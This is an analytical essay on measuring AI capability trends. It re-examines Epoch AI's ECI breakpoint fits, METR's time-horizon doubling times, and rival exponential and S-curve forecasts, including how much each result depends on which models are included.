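In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had risen almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. Epoch had scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but fitted only the 17 that set a record, using two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Of the 5,000 breakpoint dates tried, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The fitted slope is 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1).

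Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The single line has an AIC of 48.8 and a BIC of 50.4, and the joined lines have 43.6 and 47.0. Epoch converts the AIC difference into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of a bend. This overstates the evidence from only 17 data points, and the standard small-sample correction to AIC lowers the ratio to about four. When Epoch resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, the joined lines had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%.

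The slope before the breakpoint depends on only six of the 17 records, and four of those came within 14 weeks of each other in the winter of 2021–22. Their scores are also uncertain. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the four, has an interval from 94 to 127, which is wider than the rise in the record between December 2021 and April 2024. Epoch urges caution with scores from before 2023.

The date of the bend is also uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch nevertheless describes the acceleration as roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models. A likely explanation for the early dates is that the fitted lines have to meet, so if reasoning models raised the record abruptly, the best fit must start climbing earlier to reach the new level.

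Ho and colleagues found nearly the same bend with an earlier version of the index. Their slope rose by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of their threshold of two for detecting an acceleration. When they tested the method on simulated data, it usually detected a real doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. The false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the data. A bend in a short series of records is therefore weak evidence of acceleration unless other measures also show it.

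### The same fit for other sets of models

Epoch published the scores of all 149 models, so anyone can repeat the joined fit on other sets of models. The table below gives the slopes in ECI points a year, with the breakpoint kept at 8 April 2024.

| Models in the fit | Number | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models from December 2021 (Epoch's fit) | 17 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
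| Record-setting models from GPT-4 onwards | 13 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |
| Open-weight records from LLaMA-65B onwards | 15 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 1.6 |
| All models from December 2021 | 149 | 8.4 | 24.8 | 2.9 |
| All models from 2023 onwards | 140 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 1.1 |

Both overall record series show an acceleration, and the later slope barely depends on the starting model. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one does depend on it, because the earlier slope is poorly measured. Starting at GPT-4 leaves only two records before the breakpoint, less than a point apart, so the ratio of 6.1 mostly reflects how long GPT-4 went without a serious rival. Epoch notes that leaving out pre-2023 models doesn't substantially change its conclusions, which is true of the direction of the change in slope but not of its size.

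Open-weight records also sped up. The only point this series shares with the overall records is LLaMA-65B, at the start of the 2023 data, and it wasn't an overall record in Epoch's fit. The open-weight speedup could still have the same causes as the overall one, since open-weight developers adopted many of the same methods.

In the fit to all models, the size of the acceleration depends on nine early releases. These nine, from 2021 and 2022, have an average score of 101.1, and the 35 models from 2023 average 100.6. Most of the early nine were the largest models of their day, such as Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher, whereas many of the 2023 models were small open ones, so the similar averages don't mean that developers made no progress. Including the early nine flattens the first trend line and produces a large acceleration. Without them, the first line is almost as steep as the later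 one.

Joined lines also fit the average badly, because the average jumped in spring 2024, when testers added fewer small models. Separate lines through the models from 2023 onwards rise 9.7 points a year before the breakpoint and 18.6 after it, with a jump of 11 points between them. For the same 140 models, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 1.9 with separate lines and 1.1 with joined lines.

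Epoch's newer data suggest the opposite. In the September 2026 table, the spring average rose 23 points in 2023–24 but only 11 in 2025–26, while the record rose 4 points in the first period and 15 in the second.

### Eight curves and four preparations

The most direct published test of whether the acceleration depends on the choice of models is Epoch AI's April 2026 study. It used four measures of capability:

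- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming

Epoch prepared each measure in four ways: records, named releases, the daily maximum and daily interpolation between records. It fitted eight curves to each version. The curves ranged from a single straight line, which was the slowest, to a hyperbola, which was the fastest and reaches infinity on a finite date. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, allowing both a jump and a change of slope.

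Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, whereas the December study had judged its fit on the same data used to make it. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of a series, used it to predict everything later, then added one observation to the early part and repeated the process. Its main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the six months after the fitted data. Epoch counted a curve among the best if removing a single observation, or a block of daily data, put it ahead of the overall winner in at least 5% of cases.

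Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across those three, and they showed reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. In Epoch's September 2026 fit, non-reasoning models improve by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14, a ratio within the same range.

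WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. The test gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on these conditions in recent training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. On this evidence, the choice of test affected the conclusion more than the choice among sets of leading models did.

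Epoch's high-level conclusions held under all four preparations, but these cover only leading models. The two daily versions use the same record-setting models as the first preparation, with different weights, and the remaining one uses named releases. The study therefore shows that the acceleration doesn't depend on lucky records or on how often companies release models. It didn't fit trends to all models or to open-weight models, so it can't show whether progress also sped up for the average release.

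Using only record-setting models also makes it harder to identify the cause of an acceleration. After September 2024, almost every record-setting model was a reasoning model, so model type and release date changed together. A wider set includes reasoning and non-reasoning models released in the same months, which would help separate the effect of reasoning from that of time.

### METR's doubling times

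METR also fits its main trend to frontier models. Its comparison of its two task suites includes 33 models for version 1.0, 17 of them state of the art at release, and 14 models for version 1.1, 11 of them state of the art. The doubling time since 2023 is 165 days in version 1.0 (interval 129 to 211) and 131 days in version 1.1 (107 to 161). Both the tasks and the models changed, so the difference could come from either.

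METR's published estimates allow a partial separation. METR's table of changes gives estimates from both versions for six models that held the record on release: two GPT-4 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A line fitted to those six gives these doubling times.

| Estimates used for the same six models | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Version 1.0 for all six | 172 days |
| Version 1.1 for the two GPT-4 models, version 1.0 for the rest | 145 days |
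| Version 1.1 for all six | 137 days |

For the same set of models, the new estimates shorten the doubling time by 35 days, close to the published difference of 34 days. The smaller set of models therefore explains little or none of the change. Most of the change comes from the two oldest models, whose horizon estimates METR lowered by 35% and 57%.

The new estimates differ mainly because METR changed the tasks. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but three models that took the new tasks on both systems had almost the same horizons. For example, o3's horizon was 116 minutes on the old system and 119 on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different trends.

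The doubling time since 2019 is 196 days in both versions. METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so both long trends use the same old estimates for them. Those early models influence the slope so much that the revisions to later models' estimates barely change it.

The starting date affects the doubling time more than the change of tasks does. In version 1.1, the doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. Part of that apparent speed-up may come from the scale, because the record in early 2024 was still between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI.

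METR says it retested only 14 models because some others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been so far from the frontier at release that they were unlikely to affect the trend. The last reason is sound for a trend fitted to record-setting models. If a model scored half the record when it was released, a moderate change in its score wouldn't make it a record-setter, so the trend line would stay the same.

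Every model affects a population trend. Epoch's copy of the version 1.0 data has 30 models from GPT-4 onwards, not counting GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct because of its late listed date. A line fitted to all 30 has a doubling time of 158 days and reaches 124 minutes on 24 November 2025. Without the eight open-weight models, the doubling time is 156 days and the line reaches 166 minutes on that date. Leaving out these weaker models raised the estimate of the typical horizon by about a third but hardly changed the slope, because they were spread over most of the period.

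The trend fitted to the 13 record-setting models in the same data has a doubling time of 173 days, so the typical tested model improved slightly faster than the record. The difference is small compared with METR's interval for the frontier trend.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) for public models. This is longer than the 89 days in version 1.1, but it doesn't show a slowdown, because the update has new and much longer tasks. METR also corrected its curve fitting in March, between the two publications.

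### A second acceleration, at one developer

According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic found that progress has roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Almost all of that period came after Epoch's breakpoint, so the finding is about a further acceleration on top of the one in 2024.

Public records give some support for acceleration. In Epoch's September table, a line fitted to the record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, rises 12.7 points a year. A line fitted to those from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 rises 18.3 points a year. The later slope is 1.4 times the earlier one, which matches METR's figure with other companies' models included. But each line is fitted to only seven models, and a three-point error in Claude Fable 5's score would change the later slope by three points a year. Four of the seven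 later models are also Pro versions.

Forecasters have already used the larger estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its rate without AI. They based this on METR's judgement that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, and on METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

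That brought forward by years their forecasts of when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. After METR's report, all of them expected it in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. If they had started from the ratio of 1.4 for all companies and kept the 80% share, the speed-up due to AI would have been about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

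The lower figure isn't necessarily better for their purpose. They want to know when AI will take over research inside a leading company, and one company's internal models are more relevant to that than public records. But if some of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with competitors, that part can't continue now that it has reached the frontier.

### Forecasts from records and from averages

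Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to record-setting models and found a rise of 0.55 units a year on their own scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points. Extending the line three years gave 4.4 units by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. By their conversion, 4.4 units corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30).

Converted to ECI points, the forecast for June 2026 was about 161, close to the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored that month. The forecast for November was about 167, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on a refitted version of the index. The gap of roughly 7 points equals about half a year of progress at the forecast rate, though some of it could come from the refit.

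Ho and colleagues also tested how well the method forecasts. They fitted a line to the records up to the start of September 2024 and compared it with models from the next year, whose capabilities it slightly underestimated. They deliberately chose the hardest starting point for the forecast, just before the first reasoning models.

Epoch's December table allows the same test for different sets of models. Each row below uses only models released before September 2024. The record is Gemini 3 Pro's, set on 18 November 2025, and the average covers the 23 models released from July to December 2025.

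| Models used for the forecast | Quantity forecast | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 record-setting models from December 2021 | Record | 142.7 | 154.0 | −11.3 |
| 5 record-setting models from GPT-4 onwards | Record | 133.7 | 154.0 | −20.3 |
| All 78 models from December 2021 | Average | 127.2 | 145.6 | −18.4 |
| All 69 models from 2023 onwards | Average | 145.4 | 145.6 | −0.2 |

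These scores come from an index fitted in December 2025, so nobody could have made exactly these forecasts in 2024. They still show how much a forecast can depend on a few early models. Both forecasts fitted to record-setting models were far too low because the pace changed soon afterwards.

The forecast in the last row nearly matched the average a year later, but this was luck. The line was steep because small models were disappearing from the data. Extended to spring 2026, it predicts an average of about 158.6, but the models released that spring average 150.9 in Epoch's September table. Forecasting the average release requires assumptions about which models developers will release, which models testers will include, and how quickly models will improve.

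Forecasts of time horizons also depended on how much of the record series the forecaster used. In January, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat under 20 hours, and she raised her median because growth might recently have been faster. She soon thought the forecast much too low, but in November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to her original median. They used new, harder tasks, so the older suite might have given different results.

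*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 commentary on METR's revision, used only the faster recent trend of about tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. The slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's results by November 2026, since their doubling time of 3.6 months is equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

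### Rival curves through the same fifteen models

Analysts who use the same models can still disagree about the shape of the trend. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve instead of an exponential to 15 record-setting models from METR's data. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had argued that any such point lay far in the future.

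The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve partly because it has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues also chose its parameters to minimise errors in minutes rather than in the logarithm of minutes, so the few most recent models dominate the total error. They acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable and that they measured the error on the same data they had fitted.

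They also proposed a mechanism, modeling capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. Each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but a new one can take over before the total slows. They proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing rapidly until the last one reaches its inflection point. Past exponential growth would then be weak evidence of future growth, which would continue only as long as researchers kept finding new technologies. Fitted to METR's data, the model puts the inflection point in November 2024 for language models and June 2026 for reasoning.

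METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The fitted curve had its inflection point in June 2025, when the record was around 100 minutes. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the fitted ceiling was only about 200 minutes. The last model in the fit was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from 19 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later and exceeded the ceiling, with a horizon of 289 minutes in version 1.0 of METR's estimates and 320 in version 1.1.

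That rules out the single S-curve but not the mechanism, which allows for further technologies. Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth remained plausible. Their fit also shows a gap in Epoch's April study. Of the study's eight curves, only those with more than one straight line can slow down, so it was much better suited to finding an acceleration than a plateau.
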